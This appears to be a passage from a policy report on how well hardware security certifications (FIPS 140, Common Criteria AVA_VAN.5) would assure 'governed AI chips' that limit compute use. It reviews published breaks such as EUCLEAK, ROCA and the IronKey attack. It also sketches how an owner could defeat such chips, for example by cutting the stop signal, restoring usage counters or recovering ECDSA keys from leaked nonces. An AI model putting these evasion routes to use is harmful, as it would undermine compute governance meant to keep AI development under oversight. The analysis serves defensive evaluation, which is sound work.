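Evaluators can also rate an attack "not practical", which gives the chip a high rating against that attack regardless of the attack's other points. Whether an attack takes too long to be practical depends on how the product is used. ENISA gives the example of a card with its own key, where the issuer deactivates the card within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is useless against that card. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile.

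The first argument does not apply to governed AI chips, because an owner who attacks their own chip will not report it lost. When evaluators need a general figure, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the life of a generation of cards. That is close to Petrie and Aarne's estimate that chips stay useful for frontier AI for 2.7 to 3.9 years.

The limits on samples depend on n, the number of chips the manufacturer expects to build. An attack becomes impractical when it needs at least this many:

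- **Identification:** n / (1 + (log n)²), up to a maximum of 2,000
- **Exploitation:** n / (1 + (log n)³), up to a maximum of 500

The logarithm is to base 10, and evaluators round the result down. For 20,000 chips, log n is about 4.3, and the limits are 1,025 for identification and 248 for exploitation. For two million AI chips, log n is about 6.3, and the formulas give 49,136 and 7,962, so the maximums of 2,000 and 500 apply instead. These maximums apply to any production run above about 55,000 chips.

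The exploitation limit makes sense for AI chips, since nobody would destroy 500 accelerators to free one. The identification limit is more doubtful. At $30,000 each, 2,000 accelerators cost $60 million, which would deter most criminals. But a state that owns 100,000 accelerators might willingly sacrifice 2% of them for a method that frees the rest.

For smaller numbers of samples, the scale errs the other way and gives too few points to attacks on expensive chips. The attacker in illustration A earns one point for using up to 29 samples. That many smartcards would cost very little, but 29 accelerators would cost $870,000. ENISA tells evaluators to consider the cost of samples, but the points depend only on how many the attack needs.

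### Where the scale stops discriminating

Equipment that costs more than €200,000 counts as bespoke, and an attack that needs several kinds of bespoke equipment scores only two points more in each phase than an attack that needs one. The longest time band is "over four months". The largest entries in the points table add up to 76, but high is the top rating, so a chip whose easiest attack scores 76 receives the same rating as one whose easiest attack scores 31.

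If the attack in illustration A needed a two-year programme with €50 million of equipment, its total would rise from 38 to 43. Identification would add one point for time and two for equipment, and exploitation would add two for equipment.

Evaluators have little reason to measure differences in this range, because they don't have to consider attacks far beyond what the specified attacker could carry out. Common Criteria's general evaluation method, *CEM:2022* (2022), doesn't require a score for an attack that is clearly beyond that attacker's ability, so a chip can pass AVA_VAN.5 without anyone knowing by how much.

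### What "high" says about a state laboratory

A state laboratory could still break a chip rated "High". Suppose one expert with a high-end ion beam and sensitive design data finds an attack in three weeks, using fewer than ten chips. Identification scores 3 + 5 + 4 + 0 + 5 = 17 points. If the expert can then repeat the attack in five days, exploitation scores 4 + 4 + 6 = 14. The total is 31, and the chip passes. Any state with a laboratory for analysing failed chips could carry out this attack, and a large company probably could too.

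The threshold on the smartcard scale is meant to separate good smartcards from weak ones, and its designers did not set it by estimating what a government could spend. CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, explained in early slides on the scale that products at what was then the highest level had to resist known attacks.

A high rating is still useful against a state if each chip takes long enough to attack, since invasive work on one chip at a time is impractical for large numbers of chips. But one cannot tell from the total score whether the attack is hard to find or hard to repeat.

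A team might use several bespoke machines and critical design data to work out exactly when to apply a voltage pulse. Identification could score 26 points: 5 for taking more than a month, 7 for multiple experts, 6 for knowledge of the chip, 1 for samples and 7 for equipment. A proficient attacker with standard equipment could then repeat the attack in less than a day, which adds 3 points for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment. The total is 33, so the chip passes AVA_VAN.5, although anyone with the script and a cheap circuit board can defeat it. For a governed AI chip, this attack is much worse than the one that scores 31.

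O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, makes the related criticism that the scale was designed for smartcards, which often hold shared keys, whereas the main danger for chips with unique keys is an attack that is easy to repeat. ENISA's rule on master keys deals with shared secrets well, but it does not solve the scaling problem. Exploitation points measure the effort of attacking one more chip, but the total score does not show them separately.

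The time bands are also too coarse to predict how long a large campaign would take. Exploitation earns zero points for time whether it takes one minute or 59. On a single workstation running day and night, exploiting 10,000 chips would take a week at one minute per chip and more than 13 months at 59 minutes per chip.

O'Donoghue also objects that the scale hardly accounts for attacks with several parts. One attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone processor combined four software vulnerabilities, each worth 6 to 8 identification points. Adding them would give 24 to 32 points. But ENISA has evaluators score the whole attack once, using the highest level of expertise and equipment that any step needs. If one expert with standard equipment needed more than a month to find all four, identification would score only 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 points. A designer who adds several layers of protection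 may therefore gain few points, even if an attacker has to defeat every layer.

The scoring also omits whether an attack leaves traces that an inspector could find and what the attacker stands to gain, both of which matter for governed AI chips. Common Criteria describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but describes the value of an asset as too subjective to relate to motivation except in a very general way.

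### How much judgement goes into a score

Common Criteria states that the values in its scale are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. The smartcard scale is one such adjustment, based on experience with smartcards. Nobody has yet adjusted it for AI accelerators.

Small disagreements can change whether a chip passes. In illustration A, another laboratory might judge that identification takes just under a month, that one expert is enough, that the design data is only restricted and that exploitation takes less than a week. Each change is one step on the scale and removes two points, so together they reduce the total from 38 to 30 and the chip fails. The developer's right to challenge the score before certification is therefore valuable, particularly when the total is close to 31.

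For someone assessing a governed AI chip, the level assigned to each factor is more useful than the total score. A description such as "three weeks, one expert, an ion beam, then five days per chip" is enough to roughly estimate the cost of the first break and of each further chip. Common Criteria requires evaluators to report the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment for every exploitable or residual vulnerability they find, but those details are in the evaluation report, which is confidential.

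A FIPS laboratory produces no comparable estimate. It records whether the module passed each test, and a coating that barely withstood the tester's hand tools gets the same result as one that would take a state laboratory months to defeat. The laboratory does not have to work out what a successful attack would require, so even a buyer who obtained the confidential physical test report would probably not find an estimate of what the first break would take, or what it would take to repeat it.

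## What certified products have failed to withstand

Researchers have broken products certified under both schemes, including some at the highest levels. Some attackers took a route that the laboratory was not required to test, others exploited a flaw that evaluators should have found, and others used a technique developed after the evaluation. The cause matters to anyone commissioning a test, because more laboratory time would have prevented only some of these failures.

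### Attacks that went around the tests

In December 2009, the German security firm SySS reported that it could unlock several models of encrypted USB drive without the password. The drives used strong encryption, but a Windows program on the owner's computer checked the password and then told the drive to unlock. The program sent the drive the same string whatever the owner's password was. SySS wrote a tool that made the program send this string whatever password was entered. Schneier (2010), in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, called the design flaw "kind of a dumb mistake". The attack did not require laboratory equipment or opening the drive's case.

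SanDisk and Verbatim drives with this flaw held FIPS 140-2 certificates, according to Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010). Nextgov counted the affected Kingston drives as uncertified, but that seems to be wrong for at least one of them, the DataTraveler BlackBox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reported that Kingston recalled this drive, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Kingston Technology DataTraveler BlackBox USB Flash Drive Receives FIPS 140-2 Certification* links it to certificate 929. NIST's *Certificate #929* (2008) lists a Level 2 module.

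NIST initially attributed the flaw to the software on the computer, not the module it had certified. That is hard to accept for the Kingston drive. Its certificate describes user authentication as "independent of the host software and hardware", but the drive opens for anyone who sends a fixed string, so authentication depends on the host. NIST had not revoked the affected certificates when Nextgov reported the story. Certificate 929 is now historical because the rules for random-number generators changed, and its record does not mention the flaw.

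The IBM 4758, an encryption module used by banks, was validated at Level 4, the highest level, under FIPS 140-1. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted its keys without touching the enclosure. They sent permitted commands in a combination that the designers of IBM's banking software had not anticipated, and the module exported its keys in a form weak enough to crack. The attack required about 20 minutes of access, one employee's key-handling permission, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. The validation covered the module's hardware and start-up software but not the banking software, which contained the flaw.

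A governed AI chip could fail in either way without triggering a tamper sensor. A driver on the owner's server might decide whether a licence is valid, or the chip might accept a sequence of valid licence commands that restores a spent allowance.

Common Criteria evaluations can have the same gap. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose evaluation treated the local network as trusted because it assumed no attacker could connect a malicious device to it. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface. The 2025 and 2026 attacks on confidential computing exploited a similar gap in vendors' promises.

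### The IronKey drive

An IronKey is an encrypted USB drive that destroys its contents after ten wrong passwords. In January 2021, the programmer Stefan Thomas had two guesses left on a drive that held the keys to 7,002 bitcoins, then worth about $220 million. Unciphered, a company that recovers lost cryptocurrency, read about him and decided to break the drive's security.

Unciphered's *Project* announced in 2023 that the company had succeeded after a year of work by cryptographers, reverse engineers and hardware specialists. With most configurations, the attack moves the password guessing off the drive, so the ten-guess limit no longer applies. Unciphered says it repeated the attack thousands of times on dozens of drives without a failure. The company sells this service, so it has a reason to advertise it, but Unciphered's *An Open Letter To Stefan Thomas* also describes a test with outsiders.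 Two visitors, one of them a *Wired* journalist, locked a handful of drives themselves, and the company opened one before the other visitor's flight home had landed.

Unciphered describes Thomas's drive as a Level 3 device. NIST's *Certificate #1149* (2009) confirms that level for the S200 and D200 models, which a laboratory first validated in June 2009. Unciphered has not published its method or its equipment, so the cause of the failure is partly a guess. It says it first worked out how the drive's chips communicate, then studied the controller's firmware and the encryption. The physical tests at Level 3 include none of these steps and concentrate on keeping people away from the chips.

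The epoxy around those chips was a modest obstacle. Skorobogatov (2021), in *Teardown and feasibility study of IronKey*, cut open the metal cases with low-cost engraving tools. He found that cured epoxy resists heat and chemicals poorly, and that a combination of methods removes it efficiently without breaking the device. He argues that the chips that hold the key and count password attempts should themselves be certified to Common Criteria EAL4 or higher.

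The IronKey is the case most like a governed AI chip. The attacker could work on the drive in private and had spare drives to practise on, and the counter meant to limit use failed. The first break took a year of skilled work, and the attack then became routine.

The brand's newer certificates would not show whether a similar attack could succeed today. NIST's *Certificate #5133* (2026) covers the IronKey Keypad 200, a different design, at FIPS 140-3 Level 3. It lists non-invasive security and mitigation of other attacks as not applicable, so it provides no evidence about whether the drive resists side-channel attacks.

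### Flaws that evaluators missed

The 2017 attack known as ROCA needed no contact with the chip. A software library from the German chip maker Infineon generated RSA keys with a hidden mathematical structure, which let an attacker calculate the private key from the public key. The discoverers estimated that this would take one processor core about 97 days for a 1,024-bit key and about 141 years for a 2,048-bit key, but an attacker could divide the work among thousands of cores. Products with the flawed library held certificates under FIPS 140-2 and the Common Criteria at EAL5+.

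A ROCA key works normally, so a test that only checks whether a key can sign and verify messages would pass it. The flaw showed up in the statistics of the public keys. *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis* (Svenda, 2025) lists the ROCA research among findings from black-box work, in which researchers run an operation many times and look for bias in the results. Smartcard evaluators missed the pattern that outside researchers found in the output, even though the evaluators had the design data.

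Two vulnerabilities discovered in 2019, TPM-Fail and Minerva, allowed attackers to recover a chip's private key by timing many digital signatures, because the time the chip took to sign a message depended on a secret number. TPM-Fail affected a security chip from STMicroelectronics with the French certificate ANSSI-CC-2018/41. Minerva affected the Athena IDProtect smartcard, certificate ANSSI-CC-2012/23. Both products also had FIPS 140-2 certificates.

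According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Minerva flaw probably arose because the card's software mistakenly called the fast functions in a certified library from the chip maker Atmel instead of the secure ones. The library offered both sets for this kind of cryptography, but only the secure set was protected against power analysis. Each component could therefore have worked as documented while the finished card leaked its key. A composite evaluation should catch this kind of error.

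### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

The most serious case for Common Criteria testing is EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon security chips. Roche (2024) demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites, and estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. From 2010 to 2024, the chips and the flawed part of their software library passed about 80 evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for trusted platform modules and AVA_VAN.5 for the others.

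The attack targets a widely used signature method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k*, called a nonce, derives a public number *r* from it and calculates:

s = k⁻¹(h + r × d) mod N

Here *h* is a digest of the message, *d* is the chip's private key and *N* is a fixed public number. Anyone who receives the signature knows everything in the equation except *k* and *d*. Someone who learns *k* for even one signature can therefore rearrange the equation and calculate the private key:

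d = r⁻¹(k × s − h) mod N

To make a signature, the chip must calculate k⁻¹, the inverse of the nonce. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. As a countermeasure, the chip first multiplied the nonce by a random number, called a mask. Roche measured the timing of the steps through the chip's electromagnetic emission and used it to recover the masked nonce. The mask was so short that a computer could then try every possible value. Infineon responded by lengthening the mask.

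An attacker has to open the case around the chip, but not the chip's own package, and needs a few minutes of measurements for each key. Roche's calculation took about 24 hours, and he expects better software to reduce this to less than an hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. He also used a €30,000 oscilloscope, which he considers unnecessary.

Developing the attack took much longer. The project lasted two years, with long pauses. Nobody can choose a YubiKey's keys, so Roche practised on a cheap programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, into which he could load keys he already knew. The smartcard, which anyone could buy, served the same purpose as an evaluator's open sample.

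These details allow a rough score on ENISA's scale for smartcards. Identification would score 6 points for more than four months of work, 5 for an expert and 3 for specialised equipment. Exploitation would score 4 for less than a week, 2 for a proficient attacker and 4 for the same equipment. The total is 24, or 26 if repeating the attack required an expert. A certification body might choose different levels for some factors, but they would have to add at least 5 points to reach the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires.

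All 80 evaluations missed the flaw. They were not independent, because they covered closely related chips and software, and laboratories normally reuse earlier results. If they had been independent and each had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been 0.95^80, or less than 2%. Eighty certificates for one family of products are therefore much weaker evidence of its security than 80 separate attempts to break it would be.

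The German certificate BSI-DSZ-CC-0782, first issued in 2012, covers an Infineon chip available with the library that contained the ROCA flaw. After ROCA became public in 2017, evaluators had a strong reason to distrust Infineon's cryptographic software. The chip still received another certificate in 2020, at EAL6+, and Roche lists it among the products with the EUCLEAK flaw.

Evaluators may have missed the flaw partly because the extended Euclidean algorithm had a reputation for being safe. Roche cites a 2020 paper that described it as safe on the grounds that nobody had published a side-channel attack on it, and he believes his attack was the first. But he became suspicious when he noticed that the operation varied in duration, which evaluators could have seen with ordinary equipment.

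The leakage test in ISO/IEC 17825 might not have detected the leak, because the chip picks a new random nonce for every signature. The average measurements for fixed and random messages would probably match even if every nonce leaked. Testers would have to control the nonce or know its value, which requires the developer's cooperation and someone who realises that the nonce matters.

Roche's work also supports giving laboratories the design. Infineon offered to send him a corrected chip to check, but he declined because the correction would be hard to confirm without the source code. He left the task to a Common Criteria laboratory, which would have the code.

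### Later techniques and accepted risks

In 2021, Roche and colleagues at the French company NinjaLab extracted a cryptographic key from Google's Titan security key, another login device, which contained an NXP chip from the P5x family. The attack took about ten hours with the device and six more of calculation. According to Roche's *EUCLEAK* slides, the P5x chips had last been certified in 2015, six years before the attack.

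Advances in attack techniques during that gap may be only part of the reason evaluators missed the flaw. By 2001, cryptographers had published the mathematics for recovering a private key from partly leaked nonces. The researchers still had to find a faint leak in a chip with countermeasures, which an evaluator in 2015 might not have been able to do. A current certificate would have required re-examining the chip.

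The difference in measurement time between Titan and EUCLEAK would matter to someone with many chips. A single workstation would need more than 11 years to take measurements from 10,000 chips at Titan's ten hours each, but about ten weeks at EUCLEAK's ten minutes each.

Some successful attacks do not contradict the certificate. In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, an American reverse-engineering specialist, showed that he could open an Infineon security chip and read its internal data with a needle. He spent about six months on the work and used a focused ion beam. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, and that independent tests had found it too demanding to affect many users. In Common Criteria terms, this is a residual vulnerability, and customers who worry about well-equipped attackers need to know about it.

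### Which failures deeper testing would cure

| Case | Certificate | Reported effort | Main cause | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758, 2001 | FIPS 140-1 Level 4 | 20 minutes of access, two days of computing, $995 board | Outside the tests | Including the banking software |
| USB drives, 2010 | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | A software tool | Mostly outside the tests | Testing the drive and its program together |
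| Infineon chip, 2010 | Common Criteria | About six months, ion beam | Attack judged too demanding | A higher threshold |
| ROCA, 2017 | FIPS 140-2 and EAL5+ | Computing only | Missed | Statistical tests of many keys |
| TPM-Fail and Minerva, 2019 | FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria | Timing of many signatures | Missed by Common Criteria; outside FIPS tests | Timing tests on the finished product |
| Titan, 2021 | Common Criteria, last certified in 2015 | Ten hours of access, six of computing | Partly a later technique | Regular reassessment |
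| IronKey, 2023 | FIPS 140-2 Level 3 | One year for a team; equipment unpublished | Probably outside the tests | Attacking the chips behind the epoxy |
| EUCLEAK, 2024 | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 | Minutes of access, up to a day of computing, €10,000–40,000 | Missed | Checking every operation that uses the nonce |

Deeper testing would be most likely to help with the flaws that evaluators missed, but only if the extra work differed from what they had already done. For example, a second team could work from the chip's outputs alone, without seeing the first team's analysis. Another three months spent on the operations that evaluators usually attack might not have revealed EUCLEAK.

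A laboratory could have spent years attacking the IBM 4758's enclosure without finding a flaw in its banking software. To prevent this kind of failure, the sponsor has to widen the target before testing starts.

No amount of testing in 2015 could guarantee resistance to the techniques of 2021. A laboratory can ask for a larger safety margin and a sponsor can pay for reassessment, but both measures require a way to replace or repair chips that fail. Roche notes that in the vast majority of cases, nobody can update the cryptographic library on a security chip already in use. The library on the YubiKeys sold with the flaw cannot be updated. An accelerator that keeps its identity key in a flawed chip that cannot be updated could remain vulnerable until its owner replaced it.

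Some failures have no single clear cause. EUCLEAK was a missed flaw that also required a new attack, and the USB drives' flaw seems to have crossed the boundary of the certified module. *SoK* (2026), a study by an evaluator at a US-accredited laboratory, instead sorts evaluation failures into nine classes by stage of the evaluation. Those classes are more useful to a developer or laboratory managing a project, whereas a customer reading a certificate mainly needs to know whether to ask for an evaluation that covers more of the product, uses a different kind of test or is more recent.

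### One flaw can affect many certificates

In June 2017, an Austrian health services provider warned EU governments about the flaw later known as ROCA. The warning named two smartcard products and the company that assembled them, but not the chipmaker. Estonia's identity cards used the same library on a different chip, and its government did not learn they were vulnerable until early September, shortly before elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards.

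Certificates can help trace such connections because they often cite the certificates of a product's components. The sec-certs project at Masaryk University in Czechia collects these references automatically. For ROCA, it linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to them. For TPM-Fail, it found six certificates that matched vulnerable firmware versions, while the original researchers had reported one. But the project's search did not lead from the Austrian warning to the Estonian card until an expert realised that the shared component was the library and restarted the search from there.

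*Chain of trust* (2024), a follow-up by the same project, found that more than 10% of all products certified under the Common Criteria rely on the security functions of just a dozen chips. A single flaw in a popular chip can thus affect a large part of the market. Evaluators can examine such a chip many times, but the EUCLEAK record shows that this may add little. If governments required several accelerator makers to use certified security chips, the makers could easily end up using the same one. A list of components should therefore include the version of every cryptographic library as well as the name of the chip.

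Attackers can also read public certification reports. The NinjaLab researchers used them to find smartcards with chips like the one in the Titan key, so they could practise on a product they controlled.

### What the certificate statistics show

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how often products certified under the Common Criteria fail, which individual cases cannot show. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and the public documents for each. Their software extracted product names, versions and assurance levels, then compared the names with those in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of publicly known flaws.

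Two of the researchers checked the matching results for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct. They chose strict settings that avoid false matches but miss some true ones.

The software found at least one known vulnerability for 5.4% of active certificates (88) and 7.4% of archived ones (274). About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The most common types were software errors, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it. They were similar to those found in open-source projects.

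The researchers then tested whether higher assurance levels go with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (one quantity always falls as the other rises) to +1 (both always rise together). A value of 0 means there is no consistent relationship.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
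|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN level | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |

Products with higher levels had almost as many known vulnerabilities, but these tended to be less severe. The correlation between AVA_VAN level and severity was −0.34, which squares to about 0.12, so the AVA_VAN ranking accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in the severity ranking. Janovsky and colleagues call this relationship strong, which is generous. Product simplicity may also explain it, because products certified at high levels are often simpler than operating systems or network equipment and so offer fewer opportunities for a severe software error.

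The study's bigger limitation for physical attacks is that it leaves smartcards out of these statistics, because the database contained only two distinct vulnerabilities for them, ROCA and the Titan flaw, affecting 23 certificates. The smartcard industry does not use the database as its main channel for reporting flaws. A year later, EUCLEAK alone concerned chips and software that had passed about 80 evaluations. The correlations therefore provide very little evidence about whether AVA_VAN.5 testing makes a chip harder to attack physically.

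The software also cannot distinguish vulnerabilities inside the target of evaluation from those outside it, so it counts flaws in uncertified parts of a product. This overstates evaluators' failures, although many customers would assume the certificate covered the whole product.

The researchers got a clearer picture of how vendors handle known flaws by reading 25 updates to certificates whose products had acquired a vulnerability since certification. One update, issued three years after the original certificate, fixed three flaws that were public before the product was certified. In several others, a vulnerability was dismissed as outside the target of evaluation, and the reasons were given in a confidential report.

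Janovsky and colleagues also argue that laboratories have an incentive to pass weak products because vendors pay them. The concern is reasonable, but their data cannot test it because the database does not distinguish flaws that a laboratory overlooked in good faith from flaws that it chose to ignore. The project also collects FIPS 140 certificates, but the researchers did not calculate vulnerability rates for them, so the study does not directly compare the two schemes.

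### How far the record can be trusted

Researchers publish successful attacks far more often than failed ones. EUCLEAK nearly went unpublished. Roche first looked for a weakness in the operation that attackers usually target and found nothing. He abandoned the project in summer 2023 after a first version of the attack did not work on the real chip, and only returned to it in early 2024. If he had not returned, there would be no public sign that a skilled researcher had spent months on the chip.

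Publication also takes time. Svenda's June 2025 list includes an entry withheld because the manufacturer still had time to respond. An attacker who wants to use a flaw, such as an intelligence agency, may never publish it. A short list of breaks from the past two years is therefore weak evidence that products have improved.

Researchers also choose targets that are famous, valuable or easy to buy. Unciphered picked the IronKey because of one man's bitcoins, and Roche describes the YubiKey 5 as the most widespread device of its kind. He did not test passports, partly because a small company has difficulty attacking products that matter to governments. AI accelerators will attract attention, but they cost $30,000 each, and few independent researchers can afford to ruin several. A governed AI chip could go for years without a published break simply because nobody outside a large company or a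 government had tried.

The public never learns of flaws that developers correct during an evaluation, which biases the record in the opposite direction. This probably hides more of the benefit of smartcard testing than of FIPS testing, because smartcard evaluators search more for unexpected attacks. Nobody outside the laboratories and certification bodies can say how much more.

Counting the published breaks under each scheme would therefore be meaningless. Calling FIPS products weak and smartcards strong would also be too simple. A specialist team needed a year to defeat the IronKey, whereas ROCA let attackers calculate keys without touching a chip that had passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

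Products that held both certificates allow a fairer comparison, because the choice of target affects both schemes equally. Both schemes missed ROCA, although both examine how a product generates keys. With TPM-Fail and Minerva, the FIPS certificate provided no evidence either way about timing attacks, because side-channel testing was not mandatory. A careful reader could have learned this from the published requirements. The Common Criteria evaluation did cover timing attacks, but its result was wrong, and this came to light only when someone else attacked the product. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the two certificates can fail a buyer in different ways.

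## The same AI accelerator under both kinds of test

Suppose a manufacturer designs an AI accelerator that draws 1,200 watts and costs $30,000. A small security block on the main chip holds the chip's unique identity key, counts how much computation the owner has used, and sends a signal that the rest of the chip needs in order to run. The chip, its memory and its voltage regulators sit in a sealed enclosure. A battery-powered circuit monitors a fine conductive mesh that runs through the enclosure's walls.

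The cooling and the tamper response follow options that Petrie and Aarne describe. Coolant circulates in a closed loop inside the enclosure and releases heat through an exchanger in the wall, so no pipe leads from outside to the chip. If someone breaks the mesh, the monitoring circuit erases the identity key and closes thousands of antifuses spread across the chip. An antifuse is a tiny switch that starts open and closes permanently when a high voltage reaches it. Once the antifuses have closed, the chip cannot compute.

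The manufacturer considers certification at FIPS 140-3 Level 3, FIPS 140-3 Level 4, and Common Criteria AVA_VAN.5. For the FIPS tests, it draws the cryptographic boundary around the whole enclosure. For the Common Criteria evaluation, it submits only the security block, as phone-chip makers do.

### FIPS Level 3

The FIPS laboratory works mostly on the outside of the enclosure. The tester tries the seals, openings and walls, opens any removable cover to check that the module erases its secrets, and checks how the accelerator responds to extreme temperatures and voltages.

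The temperature requirement needs care because the accelerator runs so hot. If a pump failed, a 1,200-watt chip could overheat within seconds, and its sensors might register the failure as an attack. The manufacturer should therefore have the module shut down when it overheats instead of erasing its secrets, because otherwise ordinary pump failures would destroy accelerators.

The accelerator would probably pass, but the laboratory would not have tested its best protection. Level 3 does not require a mesh, so the tester has no reason to drill into one. The manufacturer could leave out both the mesh and the antifuses, fit a simple switch under the cover, and earn the same certificate. The tester would also not have to inject voltage pulses or measure side channels.

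### FIPS Level 4

At Level 4, the tester has to breach the mesh and check whether the key has been erased. The most promising places to breach it are probably the heat exchanger and the connectors for power and data, where the mesh has to meet another component.

Each breach that the mesh detects ruins an accelerator, so ten such attempts would cost the manufacturer $300,000. The manufacturer could supply cheaper samples in which a detected breach lights a lamp instead of blowing the antifuses. The laboratory would still need some complete units to confirm that the real response finishes before an attacker can interrupt it.

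Petrie and Aarne describe another design, in which the chip derives its key from the electrical properties of the mesh. This design needs no battery, because a damaged mesh no longer produces the right key. But deriving the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. An attacker might do a lot of damage between two measurements, so a tester would have to attack the accelerator both while it is running and while it is switched off.

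A Level 4 pass would be good evidence that the enclosure detects ordinary attempts to break in, but weaker evidence about the accelerator's other defences. The standard requires the module to erase its secrets but not to disable itself, so the antifuses could fail without affecting the result. The manufacturer would have to document its protection against fault injection, but the amount of testing could vary greatly. Side-channel testing would still be optional, even though an owner can measure the current in the accelerator's power cable without touching the enclosure.

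### AVA_VAN.5 for the security block

A smartcard laboratory would start from the block's design files. Its evaluators would look for leaks of the identity key, errors that let the block accept a false licence, and ways to read or change its internal signals. If the security target lists the usage counter, they would also try to restore a used-up allowance. They would score each successful attack, and the block would fail if any scored below 31.

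These evaluators would normally ignore the enclosure, because it is outside the target of evaluation. They would also ignore what happens to the stop signal once it leaves the block. An owner who got through the mesh and cut the signal's path elsewhere on the chip might free the accelerator without attacking anything the evaluators had tested.

The table applies the six questions to each result.

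| Question | FIPS Level 3 | FIPS Level 4 | AVA_VAN.5 for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which secret or function? | Keys in the enclosure | Keys, and their erasure after a breach | Key and, if listed, the counter |
| Which attacker? | Someone with mostly hand tools | Someone who can also drill, grind and use solvents | Skilled specialists with laboratory equipment |
| Which boundary? | Enclosure | Enclosure | Security block |
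| Cost of the first break? | No estimate | No estimate | Estimated for attacks that worked, in a confidential report |
| Cost of each further chip? | No estimate | No estimate | Estimated in the same report |
| Does tampering show? | Yes, if it damages a seal or the case | Yes, if the mesh detects it | Not part of the score |

The manufacturer could obtain both a Level 4 and an AVA_VAN.5 certificate, and the accelerator would be better tested than with either one. But neither evaluation would directly test the wiring between the security block and the computing circuits. The FIPS tester would test only the enclosure around the wiring, and the smartcard evaluators would not test the wiring at all because it is outside the security block.

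### Security blocks in phone processors

Phone makers have already faced part of this problem. A phone processor contains circuits from many design teams, and one small block may hold the keys for payments and digital identity. Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023), registered as PP-0117, sets requirements for such blocks, including at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. BSI, the German certification body, lists the profile as valid until December 2033 in *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC)* (2023).

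PP-0117 covers the threats that smartcard chips face and adds attacks that go through the host chip. An attacker might use the host's power management to disturb the block, or misuse the host's debugging connections. Eurosmart warns that electrical noise from the rest of the chip can make power analysis harder but does not prevent it. A 1,200-watt accelerator would be much noisier than a phone, but under this profile its manufacturer could not rely on the noise alone for protection.

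The evaluation does not cover the host chip's development. A manufacturer can reuse the results for the same block in a different chip, but only if the connections to the host, the factories and the manufacturing process all stay the same. An accelerator maker that moves to a new process would therefore need a new evaluation.

The profile also covers blocks built in programmable logic, which engineers can configure after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne suggest using programmable logic in governed AI chips to check the rules. Outsiders can inspect its configuration, and its regular structure may make hidden alterations easier to find.

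Eurosmart (2024), in a statement published with the second version of PP-0117, says that products meeting the profile are used in smartphones, other connected devices and cars. However, the best-documented precedents are Qualcomm security blocks certified under PP-0084, the older profile for separate security chips and the basis for PP-0117. The table draws on BSI's *Qualcomm Secure Processing Unit SPU230 in SDM855 SoC with MCP* (2023), certificate data from sec-certs, and *Qualcomm Secure Processor Unit SPU300* (Mujal, 2026), the Dutch certification report for a newer block.

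| | SPU230 | SPU300 |
|---|---|---|
| Host chip | Snapdragon 855 | Snapdragon SM8850 |
| Manufacturing process | 7-nanometre | 3-nanometre |
| Target of evaluation | Block, its software, and a package with memory stacked on the processor | Block, its start-up code and its operating system |
| Profile | PP-0084 | PP-0084 |
| Level | EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 | EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5 |
| Certified | March 2023 | January 2026 |

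The SPU300 shows that a smartcard laboratory can complete an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation of a block made with one of the most advanced processes available.

The evaluation was also unusually thorough. Mujal reports 40.4 weeks of testing, about three times ENISA's guideline for a new chip. The evaluators spent 45% of their attack time on fault injection and 54% on side channels, leaving about 1% for everything else, including probing wires and editing the circuit. Even if they had spent all 40.4 weeks on attacks, the remainder would have been no more than a few working days.

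They may have had a good reason, because probing a 3-nanometre circuit is extremely difficult and could be clearly beyond the specified attacker's abilities. The certificate therefore provides strong evidence about faults and side channels but little direct evidence about rewiring the block, which matters if the attacker is a state with a modern ion beam.

The certificate has other limits that would matter for an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would like governed chips to use digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. The block can make these signatures, but the evaluation excluded this function. The block also supports some keys that are too short to resist an attacker with high attack potential, so a buyer would have to make sure the manufacturer had chosen a longer one.

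### What the rest of the chip can undermine

In its security target for the SPU300, Qualcomm (2026) treats the rest of the processor as external. The other parts send requests to the SPU300 much as a card reader does to a smartcard. The SPU300 should keep its keys secret even if an attacker takes over the phone's main processor.

However, the block depends on the host for power and a clock signal, and it keeps its software in memory outside its boundary. The host can disable it by withholding any of these. This does little harm in a phone, which cannot make a payment without the block. In a governed AI chip, it has the same effect as unplugging a retrofitted device, and the owner escapes the rules unless the computing circuits also stop.

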